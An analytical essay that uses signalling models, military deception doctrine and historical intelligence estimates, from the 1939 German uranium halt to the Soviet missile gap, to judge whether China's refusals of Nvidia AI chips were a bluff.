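In the model, a small power can invest in advanced weapons, though the investment may fail. A big power cannot see whether the small power is armed unless the small power admits inspectors. Inspections are inexpensive and always accurate. The big power may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always attacks, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed. There is also a small chance that the small power's leader is someone who might share the weapons with terrorists, and inspectors cannot detect whether this is so.

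An unarmed small power refuses inspections to keep opportunists unsure whether it is armed. An armed one may also refuse, because the big power might take disclosure as a sign of a dangerous leader and attack. If both refuse, observers cannot use the refusal to tell them apart. The model also has an equilibrium in which the small power reveals everything, so what observers can infer from a refusal depends on what they have come to expect.

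Ambiguity can also reduce the spread of weapons. Under full disclosure, the small power always invests, because opportunists will attack if they learn that it is unarmed. Under ambiguity, doubt about whether it is armed gives it some protection, so it may invest less often if weapons are expensive enough. When weapons are very expensive, even the big power is better off not knowing whether the small power is armed. When weapons are cheaper, opportunists would prefer to know, because under ambiguity they sometimes attack an armed state and sometimes spare an unarmed one.

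The same reasoning can be applied to AI, with export controls in place of the attack. An opportunist in Washington would restrict chips only if the restriction would hurt China. Beijing would then gain from leaving the quality and supply of its chips unclear, so its silence would be weak evidence of either strength or weakness. The result about reduced investment is much less likely to carry over. Baliga and Sjöström assume that an ordinary leader gets no benefit from the weapons in peacetime, but AI chips are useful every day. China would therefore have good reason to keep improving its chips even if doubt about them fully protected it from export controls.

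### Whom a ban is meant for

In all of these models, the state acts with a foreign observer in mind, but a chip ban may be meant mainly for people at home. Holmes lists domestic constituents, hostile leaders and allies among the audiences for displays of military strength. A Chinese order to stop buying Nvidia's chips has at least two domestic audiences. AI companies learn that they must adapt their software to Huawei's chips, and chipmakers learn that they will have customers if they expand.

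If these were the intended audiences, the benefit of impressing foreigners played little part in the decision. The analyst can then drop V from the calculation and estimate how often a government with inadequate chips would give such an order for domestic reasons. It would probably do so often, as the protection explanation implies. The order would therefore be poor evidence of how well the chips already work, though it would be good evidence of what Beijing wants Chinese companies to do.

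The way Beijing communicated its refusals suggests that they were aimed at a domestic audience. A government that wanted to advertise its self-sufficiency would probably have announced its main refusals itself, but foreigners learned of them from unnamed sources. However, officials can leak deliberately, and the internet regulator publicly announced that it had summoned Nvidia. Beijing may have meant the public complaint for Nvidia and Washington, and the private order for Chinese firms.

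Foreign observers can also mistake a company's message for a state's. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military analysts repeatedly linked AlphaGo's victories over the best human Go players to the power of the American state. AlphaGo was built by DeepMind, a British laboratory. An American analyst could similarly mistake a Huawei product launch intended for customers for a message from the Chinese state.

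Knowing the audience also helps an analyst decide how far to trust a message. Foreign journalists cannot easily check an official's claim that Chinese chips are good enough, but engineers at Alibaba or ByteDance, who have used the chips, can. Officials therefore have less room to exaggerate to these companies. The July 2026 rule that buyers must justify not using a Chinese chip carries extra weight because officials addressed it to the people best able to judge the chips.

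## Deliberate deception and tests for it

A government that bans foreign chips only to look strong is attempting a simple deception, because it needs just one public act. Governments at war have run far more elaborate deceptions, hiding some evidence and planting other evidence to mislead a particular enemy commander. Military planners and intelligence analysts have written a great deal about how these deceptions work and how to detect them. Their methods also help in judging whether China was bluffing when it refused Nvidia chips.

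### Hiding the true and showing the false

Godson and Wirtz, in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, use "denial and deception" to mean the combined information operations a country uses to pursue its aims. Denial keeps true information from an opponent, as when a chipmaker keeps its yields secret. Deception supplies false information, as when the chipmaker publishes a false yield. Secrecy alone is poor evidence of deception, because companies also keep secrets for ordinary commercial reasons.

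Barton Whaley, an American researcher, collected historical cases of military surprise. According to EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on disinformation, he distinguished six ways to deceive. Three hide something real and three show something false. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) describes how each one works. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Trick | What the deceiver does | Possible example in AI |
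|---|---|---|
| Masking | Makes the real thing blend into its background | Houses AI chips in an ordinary commercial data centre |
| Repackaging | Makes the real thing look like something else | Ships Nvidia servers under another product's label |
| Dazzling | Overwhelms observers with extra signals | Announces so many chip projects that outsiders can't tell which matter |
| Mimicking | Copies the features of something familiar | Presents a model trained on Nvidia chips as trained on Huawei's |
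| Inventing | Creates something that does not exist | Publishes specifications for a chip nobody has made |
| Decoying | Offers a false alternative to draw attention | Shows visitors one factory while the main work happens at another |

Deceivers usually need to hide the truth and also support a false story. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) describes a planner who conceals the pattern of the real operation and then gives a false plan a convincing pattern. If China wanted to seem self-sufficient, it would similarly have to hide its smuggled Nvidia chips and display Huawei's.

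*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) separates deceptions that multiply the possibilities an opponent must consider from those that point to one wrong answer. The Allies used the first kind before the Normandy landings of 1944, when they threatened invasions from Scandinavia to the eastern Mediterranean, which helped to keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans. Germany used the second kind before it attacked the Soviet Union in 1941. It passed off its build-up on the border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain. It also encouraged a rumour that it would issue an ultimatum before any attack, and Stalin waited for one.

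According to the bluff explanation, Beijing has been trying to convince Washington of one false claim, that Chinese chips are good enough. But its unpublished orders and partial exceptions have mostly left outsiders unsure. That fits an attempt to create uncertainty better, although ministries that don't explain their decisions can have the same effect unintentionally.

### How a deception operation works

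Deception planners start with what they want the enemy to do, because a deception that changes the enemy's beliefs but not his actions has failed. Using the "see, think, do" method in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, they ask whether the enemy will see a staged event, draw the intended conclusion and then act on it.

The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) defines the parts of a deception operation, and the Allied plan to protect the Normandy landings illustrates them. The target is the person with authority to take the desired action, in this case Hitler, who could move German divisions. The desired perception was that the main invasion would come at the Pas de Calais. The supporting story was that Normandy was only a preliminary attack and a larger army was waiting in south-east England. The Allies had 35 to 40 divisions for the invasion and made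 the Germans believe they had about twice as many. Their channels included double agents, rumours, bombing and simulated troop concentrations. For feedback, they read coded German messages and learned from them whether Hitler believed the story. Powerful German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after the landings.

Planners also look for "competing observables", visible events that contradict the story. They can hide these, block the channel through which the enemy would see them, or accept the risk. They try to tell few lies. The Joint Chiefs recommend a very high proportion of true indicators, so that the enemy can verify most of what he sees. An analyst who confirms nine of the ten details in a Huawei announcement has therefore learned little about the tenth, which may be the number of chips Huawei can make.

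The story must also seem within the deceiver's means. In 1943 the Allies simulated preparations to invade France that September, but German intelligence judged that Britain lacked the forces, and Germany did not reinforce the coast.

### Strengthening what the target already believes

It is generally easier to strengthen a belief than to change it. US doctrine calls this Magruder's principle, after the Confederate general John Magruder, who had to slow George McClellan's advance on Richmond in the American Civil War. McClellan already overestimated the size of the army he faced, and Magruder encouraged him to keep doing so. The Allies had the same advantage in 1944, because Hitler already expected an invasion at the Pas de Calais.

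Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, cites Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases where someone attempted it, and in 79 per cent of the cases the deceiver exploited what the victim already believed. If both percentages refer to the same cases, deceptions that did not exploit existing beliefs still worked at least 57 per cent of the time. Exploiting an existing belief therefore helps a deceiver but isn't necessary. Historians are more likely to know about deceptions that succeeded, so the true success rate may be well below 91 per cent.

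Magruder's principle implies that which deceptions an observer of China is vulnerable to depends on what the observer already believes. An American official who thinks export controls are crippling China will readily believe a staged complaint about a chip shortage, while one who thinks the controls are futile will readily believe a staged show of confidence. Each should be most careful with evidence that confirms their own view, because a deceiver who understood them would fake that evidence.

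### Why deception succeeds and why analysts imagine it

Heuer, who later published the standard version of ACH, attributed the success of deception to ordinary habits of thought. People form impressions quickly, often from poor early evidence, and are slow to revise them. Intelligence also arrives in small pieces. No single piece may be enough to change an analyst's mind, and few analysts have time to review all the pieces together.

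These habits can protect a deception even when the deceiver makes mistakes. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to expose one of its own double agents so that the Germans would trust the others more. The Germans still believed he was loyal to them, however blatantly he behaved. Impressions can also outlast the evidence for them. In one experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received random feedback on their performance. They kept their false impressions of their ability even after the researchers explained that the feedback was random. An analyst who learns that a report on Huawei's output was planted may still believe the figure in it.

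Heuer also found that people tend either to reject a doubtful report completely or to treat it as certain. If a conclusion depends on three independent reports all being true, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 51 per cent. Much of what outsiders know about Beijing's chip decisions depends on doubtful reports of this kind, from unnamed sources.

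Analysts also see deception where there is none. Whaley found ten cases in which one side got hold of detailed plans for an enemy attack. The recipients believed all five of the fake plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones as fakes. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack, but the offer was sincere.

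Telling analysts to be more alert to deception may therefore make matters worse. Someone who suspects deception doubts the evidence in general, relies more on existing beliefs, and dismisses whatever contradicts them. If a deceiver is exploiting those beliefs, the dismissed evidence is likely to be the true part.

### Is a tradition of deception evidence?

Commentators who accuse a rival of deception sometimes cite its military tradition as evidence. For Russia, they may cite *maskirovka*, a military term for camouflage, concealment and deception. For China, they usually quote Sun Tzu, who wrote that all warfare is based on deception and advised those who are capable to pretend they are not.

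Daniel and Herbig discuss research that compared Soviet and Chinese habits of deception. William Harris associated the Soviet Union with false war scares, disinformation and efforts to make others overestimate its forces. The Soviet fly-past of bombers in 1955 became a famous example of such exaggeration. Harris thought Chinese strategists preferred to lure an enemy in deeply and to combine several stratagems. Scott Boorman argued that deception came easily to Chinese commanders because people in China expected it in everyday life, as a way to save face. Daniel and colleagues found such links suggestive but not yet well established.

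A maxim is weak evidence about a particular act because it applies equally to all of a country's acts. Sun Tzu's advice was also available when Chinese companies were buying Nvidia's chips freely. His best-known maxim also fits the bluff explanation poorly, since he advised the strong to look weak, and a bluffing China would be weak and trying to look strong. If an analyst can find a maxim for either reading, the tradition isn't evidence for one over the other.

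The United States also has a tradition of deception. *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024) recounts Reuters's finding that the Pentagon secretly used fake social-media accounts to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. Few American analysts would infer from this that a given Commerce Department licence was a trick. Heuer noticed the same double standard inside the CIA, where analysts of the Soviet Union attributed Soviet behaviour to circumstances and Chinese behaviour to the nature of the Chinese, while analysts of China did the reverse.

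An organisation's own record is more useful. Daniel and Herbig expect deception more often from organisations that have staff and doctrine for it, and from leaders who have used it before. China's planning commission and internet regulator, which handled the chip decisions, are less obvious sources of deception than its army or intelligence service.

### Adding deception to ACH

Stech and Elsässer, of the American research organisation MITRE, worried that ACH could make analysts easier to deceive. An analyst who asks only whether evidence fits a hypothesis may never ask how easily an opponent could have produced the same evidence. In the earlier krypton example, a country with no nuclear programme might release the gas to suggest that it had one, as a cheap way to frighten its neighbours.

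In their version of the method, analysts first list mutually exclusive hypotheses, including ones in which the opponent is hiding or faking something. The software adds "other" to make the list complete. The analysts then list the evidence and estimate how likely each item would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, connects each hypothesis to the events it would cause and each event to the reports that would follow. The software finds the observations that would change the conclusion most, including things that should have happened but did not. A deceiver most needs to hide or fake these observations, so analysts should look for them first.

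The possibility of planted evidence enters through the second probability. Suppose an apparently leaked test shows a Huawei chip matching Nvidia's. As an illustration, give such a leak a probability of 0.6 if Chinese chips are adequate and 0.05 if they are not and nobody plants it. The likelihood ratio is then 12. Now suppose that a government with inadequate chips would plant such a leak 30 per cent of the time, and would succeed in 90 per cent of those attempts:

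P(leak | inadequate) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305

The likelihood ratio falls to about 2. The leak is still evidence for adequate chips, but much weaker evidence than it first appeared.

Stech and Elsässer also distinguish local from global deception. A lying informant who wants more money, or a faulty sensor, distorts one source at a time. A government running a coordinated deception has to make many sources agree over a long period. An analyst can't tell which is happening from a single false report and has to compare sources.

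### The Midway example

Stech and Elsässer tested their method on the Battle of Midway. In June 1942 the Japanese navy planned to seize the island and destroy the American carriers when they came to defend it. American codebreakers had worked out about 90 per cent of the plan. The US fleet used false radio traffic to suggest that its carriers were still in the south-west Pacific, and then ambushed the Japanese force, sinking four carriers.

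The researchers assigned starting probabilities to what the Japanese might have expected and updated them with the intelligence Japan had received.

| What the US fleet would do | Start | April 1942 | May 1942 | 3 June 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be surprised, then come to Midway's aid | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| Be surprised and not respond | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| Know of the plan and wait in ambush | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |
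| Something else | 1% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Raising the probability of an ambush from 9 to 98 per cent requires the combined evidence to be about 500 times as probable under that hypothesis as under the others. The researchers chose the probabilities behind this figure sixty years after the battle, knowing who had won. When they only marked whether each of 18 items supported each hypothesis, the result was almost a tie. Nine items favoured an ambush and seven counted against it, while nine favoured no American response and eight counted against it. One of the nine items favouring an ambush was a sighting of American carriers on the morning of the battle, too late to help with planning.

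The Japanese also came closer to the truth than the example suggests. On 2 June the naval staff in Japan estimated that the Americans had discovered the plan and might be sending carriers to ambush the fleet. The carrier force never received the staff's message, a failure that better analysis would not have corrected.

Deception happened at Midway, so that case can't show how often the method would raise false alarms. Researchers would need to try it on cases where there was no deception, such as Sadat's visit, without telling the analysts the outcome.

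The most useful suggestion in this example comes from R. V. Jones, a British wartime scientific intelligence officer, who recommended forcing a suspected deceiver to reveal more. If the Japanese had feinted towards New Guinea or Australia in late May, the Americans could not have met the attack with false radio traffic, so their carriers would have had to appear there or be conspicuously missing.

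### What makes a deception hypothesis testable

The main objection to deception hypotheses is that they can explain any evidence. Heuer wrote that once an analyst assumes deception, the hypothesis is "almost immune to disconfirmation". His example was Yuri Nosenko, an apparent Soviet defector whose honesty the CIA struggled to judge. An officer convinced that Nosenko was a plant could explain his accurate statements as bait and his inaccurate ones as lies.

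Probability theory limits how well a bluff can explain every outcome. After China blocked the H200 in January 2026, it could keep refusing the chip, admit a limited number or open the market. A determined analyst could explain any of these as part of a bluff: continued refusal keeps up the show, a limited opening relieves the shortage, and a full opening means the bluff has served its purpose. But the probabilities of the three outcomes under the bluff hypothesis cannot add up to more than 1. If the analyst gives each a third, and a limited opening has a probability of 0.5 under the protection explanation, as in the earlier worked example, then the limited opening that followed favours protection by 1.5 to 1. A hypothesis that spreads its probability over every outcome becomes less likely relative to one that gave more probability to what happened. Analysts should write down their probabilities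 beforehand, because choosing them after seeing the outcome can hide this disadvantage.

Those probabilities depend partly on the resources a deception would use and what it would gain. The Joint Chiefs warn that deception often takes substantial resources that could have gone into fighting. The U.S. Army also advises holding back deceptive assets until the stakes are high, as Britain did with its double agents before Normandy. A long deception that uses many resources for a small gain should therefore start with a low probability.

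Deception gets harder as the target gains more channels to check, because the deceiver has to make them agree, but it is more convincing if the deceiver controls them all. US doctrine calls this Jones' dilemma, after the same R. V. Jones. Suppose three reports from different channels indicate that Huawei's chips are adequate. With the earlier numbers, and a 50 per cent chance of faking each report independently, their agreement favours adequate chips by 5.7 to 1. If Beijing controls all three channels and can fake them together 90 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 0.8 to 1. Their agreement counts slightly against adequate chips in that case, because genuine reports would agree less often than faked ones.

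Channels that the deceiver can't control are the most valuable for detecting deception. Britain controlled almost everything that German intelligence learned from inside England, but in the Mediterranean independent German agents kept reporting, which made deception there less precise. Uncontrolled evidence doesn't guarantee detection, however. Every case in Whaley's study included some warning that the victim could have noticed.

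### Testing the bluff explanation

If China's refusals were a bluff, we first need to identify the decision Beijing wanted from Washington. It was most likely a relaxation of export controls, which Washington offered in December 2025 by making the H200 available. The offer served as an unintended test, like the feint that Jones' approach would have recommended to the Japanese. A government that was short of chips and bluffing to get better ones could then have bought the H200, but Beijing blocked it.

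Beijing may have been bluffing to get Blackwell chips or an end to all controls. But going months without H200s was a far greater sacrifice than discouraging purchases of the H20 had been, and it was uncertain whether the United States would make either concession.

Evidence from these channels also conflicts with the story that China no longer needs Nvidia. The price of H200 servers, over which Beijing has little direct control, pointed to a shortage. Beijing has much more influence over what Chinese executives say in public, and officials running a careful deception would have tried to prevent the Tencent president's warning about delayed models.

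The permits of July 2026 are weaker evidence against a bluff than they appear in the earlier matrix, because a bluffing government might well let in some chips quietly to limit the damage. But most of Beijing's earlier chip decisions had leaked, so officials had little reason to expect this one to stay secret.

A coordinated campaign to make Washington believe in Chinese self-sufficiency is therefore unlikely. Some officials may still have welcomed the impression of strength that the refusals created. That is plausible, but it would be true under almost any of the other explanations, so it adds little to a forecast of China's capability.

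## German and Soviet weapons estimates checked against the facts

Between 1939 and 1961, scientists and intelligence officers tried to work out how close a foreign power was to a new weapon, often from little more than a trade restriction, a parade or a boast. Evidence from captured scientists, spies, satellite photographs and declassified files has since shown whether several of their judgements were right. Outsiders can't yet check the Chinese government's records to settle the similar question of whether it was bluffing about Nvidia's chips.

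### Germany's halt to uranium sales, 1939

In the summer of 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard learned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. A few months earlier, chemists in Berlin had discovered that uranium atoms can split and release energy. According to Not Even Past, a history website, Szilard concluded that the halt could only mean Germany was developing an atomic bomb. He persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt.

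In the letter, Einstein (1939) was more cautious than Szilard. He wrote that Germany's early action "might perhaps be understood" on the ground that a senior German official's son worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American research on uranium.

Germany's halt to uranium exports had less alarming explanations too. The country was preparing for war and had reason to keep any scarce mineral. Its officials may have wanted uranium for research before anyone knew whether a bomb was possible, or may have wanted to keep it from other countries. A government that had only begun to consider uranium's uses would be as likely to stop exports as one with an advanced bomb project. The halt was therefore fair evidence that Germany was interested in uranium, but almost no evidence of progress. The repeated experiments in Berlin were better evidence, because they at least showed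 that German scientists were working on the problem.

Germany started a uranium programme in 1939 but never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction and came nowhere near a bomb. The Allies established this only towards the end of the war, when an American mission code-named Alsos tracked down the physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues. Heisenberg later complained that interest in atomic physics had been "negligibly small" in Germany before the war. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* interprets this as a complaint about government funding. Heisenberg had reasons to play down his work for the Nazi state, but the programme's outcome supports his claim.

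Einstein said afterwards that he would not have "lifted a finger" if he had known that Germany would fail, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. His warning was still reasonable because a small chance of a German bomb was enough to justify American research, though not a forecast that Germany would build one.

This is the closest precedent for judging China's AI capability from its refusal of Nvidia's chips, but Germany kept a material that a bomb would need, whereas China turned away chips that AI developers need. The German halt was at least consistent with trying to build a bomb. China's refusals slow its AI developers in the short run, so they are weaker evidence that China even wants to lead in AI.

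### Georgy Flyorov and the silent journals, 1942

Three years later a Soviet physicist made a similar inference and was right. Georgy Flyorov, a co-discoverer of the spontaneous splitting of uranium, was a lieutenant in the Red Army when he came across recent foreign physics journals. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical article, reports that he noticed articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on an atomic bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one too.

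Flyorov's inference was sound because the silence was hard to explain any other way. Physicists made their reputations by publishing, and fission was the most exciting discovery in their field. According to a history of fission research in Physics Today (1976), British scientists had found the idea of scientific secrecy "entirely alien" when Szilard tried to protect his earlier work on chain reactions. For the articles to disappear, many competing scientists had to give up the chance to build their reputations, all at about the same time. Wartime disruption might have reduced the number of articles in every branch of physics, but it would not have removed just one subject.

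The Americans were also unlikely to be staging the silence for Soviet readers, because they would have had to withhold real discoveries for years. Flyorov knew the subject well enough to tell which results should have appeared by then, which an ordinary intelligence officer could not have done.

JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, raises another possible explanation for part of the silence, the lack of an American response to the Soviet discovery of spontaneous fission. The Soviet Union had signed a pact with Nazi Germany in August 1939, which gave American physicists a reason to ignore Soviet work. But the pact does not explain why American physicists had stopped publishing their own research, and by 1942 the Soviet Union was fighting Germany.

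Soviet spies settled the question by reporting large British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb Geographies*. Moscow therefore had better evidence than Flyorov's before he wrote his letter, which may have had less influence than the story suggests. The army released him from the front in 1943 to work on the Soviet project.

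The silence showed that secret work existed but not how far it had progressed. Similar silence from an AI company would show much less, because these companies routinely withhold technical details for commercial reasons.

### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, by the CIA historian Steury (2005), describes the parts of the Soviet bomb programme that American analysts knew about after the war. German scientists had moved to the Soviet Union, and one group was producing uranium metal at Elektrostal, near Moscow. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Such calcium can be used to extract uranium metal, and there was no other plausible use for so much of it. The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons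 of uranium metal a month.

The calcium could mean that the Soviet programme was large and well supplied, or that Soviet planners had ordered far more than they could use. In June 1947 the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates chose the second explanation. Its analysts thought the calcium pointed to two large reactors, but they put Soviet uranium reserves at only about 2,200 tons, too little for a project of that size. They concluded that the programme was going badly. They had based their figure for the reserves on pre-war geological surveys, and the Soviet Union was already mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

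A new Soviet plant that appeared to be for extracting plutonium was an equally ambiguous clue. In a declassified estimate from July 1949, held by the National Security Archive, analysts said they might have misread the evidence, or the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the United States had done during the war.

The forecasts became less accurate as the analysts did more work. In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the CIA considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable, according to the memorandum in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. It repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The test came almost four years before the most probable date and about ten months before the earliest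 possible date.

American instruments detected the explosion, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. Moscow had not known that the United States could detect a test, according to History News Network. CIA analysts were unprepared for the test itself. Three days before the announcement, they issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*.

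Analysts erred partly because they based their Soviet timetable on the American project. They overlooked several Soviet advantages, including espionage, German expertise and the certainty that a bomb would work. They also put too much faith in Western controls. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade uranium ore and restricted exports of equipment for processing it. Some of the richest ore was more than half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. Analysts correctly saw this as a handicap but underestimated how much effort Stalin would put into overcoming it.

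The calcium shipments were direct evidence of what the Soviet programme was consuming, but the CIA discounted them because they conflicted with an older estimate of what the programme could obtain. Analysts who judge China mainly by the chips it cannot buy could make the same mistake. A well-supported report that Chinese factories were using far more high-bandwidth memory than analysts thought they could get would deserve more weight than the CIA gave the calcium shipments.

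### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, the Soviet Union's Aviation Day, American air attachés in Moscow watched formations of ten, nine and nine Bison bombers, new jets that seemed able to reach the United States. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official history, describes the display as a trick. About ten aircraft appear to have circled and flown past again, so that observers thought they had seen at least 20 and assumed a fleet of up to 40. But the journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, notes that nobody has ever confirmed this theory, so the best-known deception of the period may not have happened.

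US Air Force analysts assumed that the Bison bombers on display were about half of those in existence. Their calculation also used the size of the Moscow factory and assumed that it was working two shifts, was becoming more efficient and would soon be joined by a second plant. CIA economists suspected instead that the Soviets had flown every Bison they had. The economists had studied photographs of the tail numbers, which ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This suggested that the factory built Bisons in batches of five, not the batches of ten that the Air Force's calculation required.

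The official estimate of March 1956 agreed with the Air Force. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, a turboprop bomber, in service by mid-1959. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in service, so the estimate was at least three and a half times the actual number. The estimate did include the caveat that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead, which it did.

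The American U-2 spy plane did much to settle the matter. In July 1956 it photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and none of them had any Bisons. By 1958 the official projections were close to reality.

The Air Force had a financial interest in high estimates of the Soviet bomber fleet, which would justify a large American fleet. Kaplan writes that analysts outside the Air Force shared its assumption that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. They therefore found evidence for 500 bombers convincing and evidence for fewer puzzling. When the bombers did not appear, according to Kaplan, the Air Force applied the same number to missiles.

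### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact.

The Soviets were testing fewer missiles than American experts had expected, and nobody had found a launch site outside the test ranges. The Air Force's explanation was that American intelligence was missing the evidence of a drive for military superiority. A panel of outside experts thought the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. Few analysts seriously considered a third explanation, that the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome, so Moscow had decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better missile.

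The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958) states that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. A footnote explains that these round numbers were "selected arbitrarily" to illustrate what Soviet industry could manage, not to predict how many missiles it would make. A reader who skipped the footnote could easily have mistaken these estimates of capacity for a forecast.

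Later estimates did make forecasts. The table shows how many operational ICBM launchers each group thought the Soviet Union would have, or did have, in mid-1961. The last official figure is for September 1961.

| Date of estimate | Army and Navy | CIA or majority view | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Low end of majority range | 140–200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| June 1961 | "A few" | 50–100 | At least 120 |
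| September 1961 | Joined the majority | 10–25 | About 50 |
| Actual number, from later analysis | 4 | 4 | 4 |

*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a CIA memorandum from May 1961, confirms the three figures for August 1960. That year the Air Force's number was four times the Army's and Navy's, although all three services had much the same evidence. A large Soviet missile force would have strengthened the Air Force's claim on the defence budget and weakened the Army's and Navy's. Companies had interests too. Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests, worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM. Symington was a former secretary of the Air Force with presidential ambitions.

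These interests explain why the estimates differed, but not why all of them were too high. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet its estimate of 150 was nearly forty times the real number. Its analysts shared the Air Force's belief that Moscow wanted a large force as soon as possible. The Army and Navy came closest, but their analysis was not necessarily better, since a low figure also suited their budgets.

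By 1960 some CIA officers had noticed how much evidence was missing. They asked American contractors what a programme of 500 missiles would involve and calculated that it might need up to half a million construction workers. An interagency group then examined about 95 suspected launch sites, including those on a list the Air Force had been reluctant to share. The group could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam.

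The agencies could not be sure that the Soviet Union lacked the missiles until they had searched the likely sites. In August 1960 the first successful Corona reconnaissance satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. By September 1961 the United States had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely, according to the declassified estimate in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. Analysts had found five confirmed or possible complexes, some unfinished.

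A rough calculation shows how strongly this counted against a large force. The estimate assumed eight launchers to a complex, so 200 launchers would have needed 25 complexes. If each had an even chance of being in the area already covered, analysts should have seen about 12 or 13, with only about a 0.2 per cent chance of seeing five or fewer. The real odds were less extreme, because the Soviets could have favoured areas that were often under cloud, but photographs showing forest without launch sites had become good evidence against a large force.

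Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had reached the same conclusion from inside. In the spring of 1961 he reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed. His report alone did not settle the matter, but the photographs soon supported it.

### Direction, size and cause

| Case | Estimate | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1939 | Germany was developing one | A research programme but no bomb | Too high |
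| Western atomic bomb, 1942 | Secret work was under way | It was | None |
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 | Almost four years late |
| Soviet heavy bombers, mid-1959 | 700 | At most about 200 | At least 3.5 times too high |
| Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 | 35 to 50 times too high |

An analyst cannot correct for these errors by always raising or always lowering estimates, because the errors ran in both directions. Like the surprise of 1949, the Soviet Union's first thermonuclear test in August 1953 came sooner than the United States expected, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles, however, were too high. After 1961, missile estimates became too low. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* describes how projections in the 1960s underestimated what Soviet leaders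 would sacrifice to match American missiles. A declassified estimate published by The Black Vault put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 1,527 by October 1972.

Many of the overestimates and underestimates arose because analysts couldn't observe what the Soviet Union was building, so they inferred it from American experience or from their own idea of Soviet aims. In 1947 this led them to underestimate the speed of the bomb programme, and ten years later it led them to overestimate the size of the missile programme. The size of an error also depended on what they were estimating. An ICBM force can grow from almost nothing to hundreds of missiles within a few years, so a mistaken belief about one Soviet decision could make a forecast wrong by a factor of 50.

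The 1949 case is a reason to be less confident that chip export controls on China are working. The bomber and missile gaps show the risk of using a Huawei product launch, or a refusal to buy from Nvidia, to measure how many good chips China can make.

### Why a list of famous failures misleads

Famous cases can show how estimates go wrong, but not how often. Historians return to the missile gap and Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003 because they were big mistakes with large consequences, while few people write about routine estimates that turned out to be right. Suppose an agency makes 100 estimates and gets ten badly wrong. If historians write about eight of the failures and two of the successes, 80 per cent of the well-known cases will be failures, compared with 10 per cent of all the estimates.

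The same files also contain some accurate estimates. The September 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, almost the same as in June, and the new evidence strongly supported that figure. It also predicted 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and later analysis put the actual number at 91. The Air Force, still dissenting, had expected about 250. The CIA economists who studied tail numbers were also right that the Air Force was overestimating Bison production. Kaplan says they worked from photographs that the air attachés had taken of the Moscow factory with long-range lenses.

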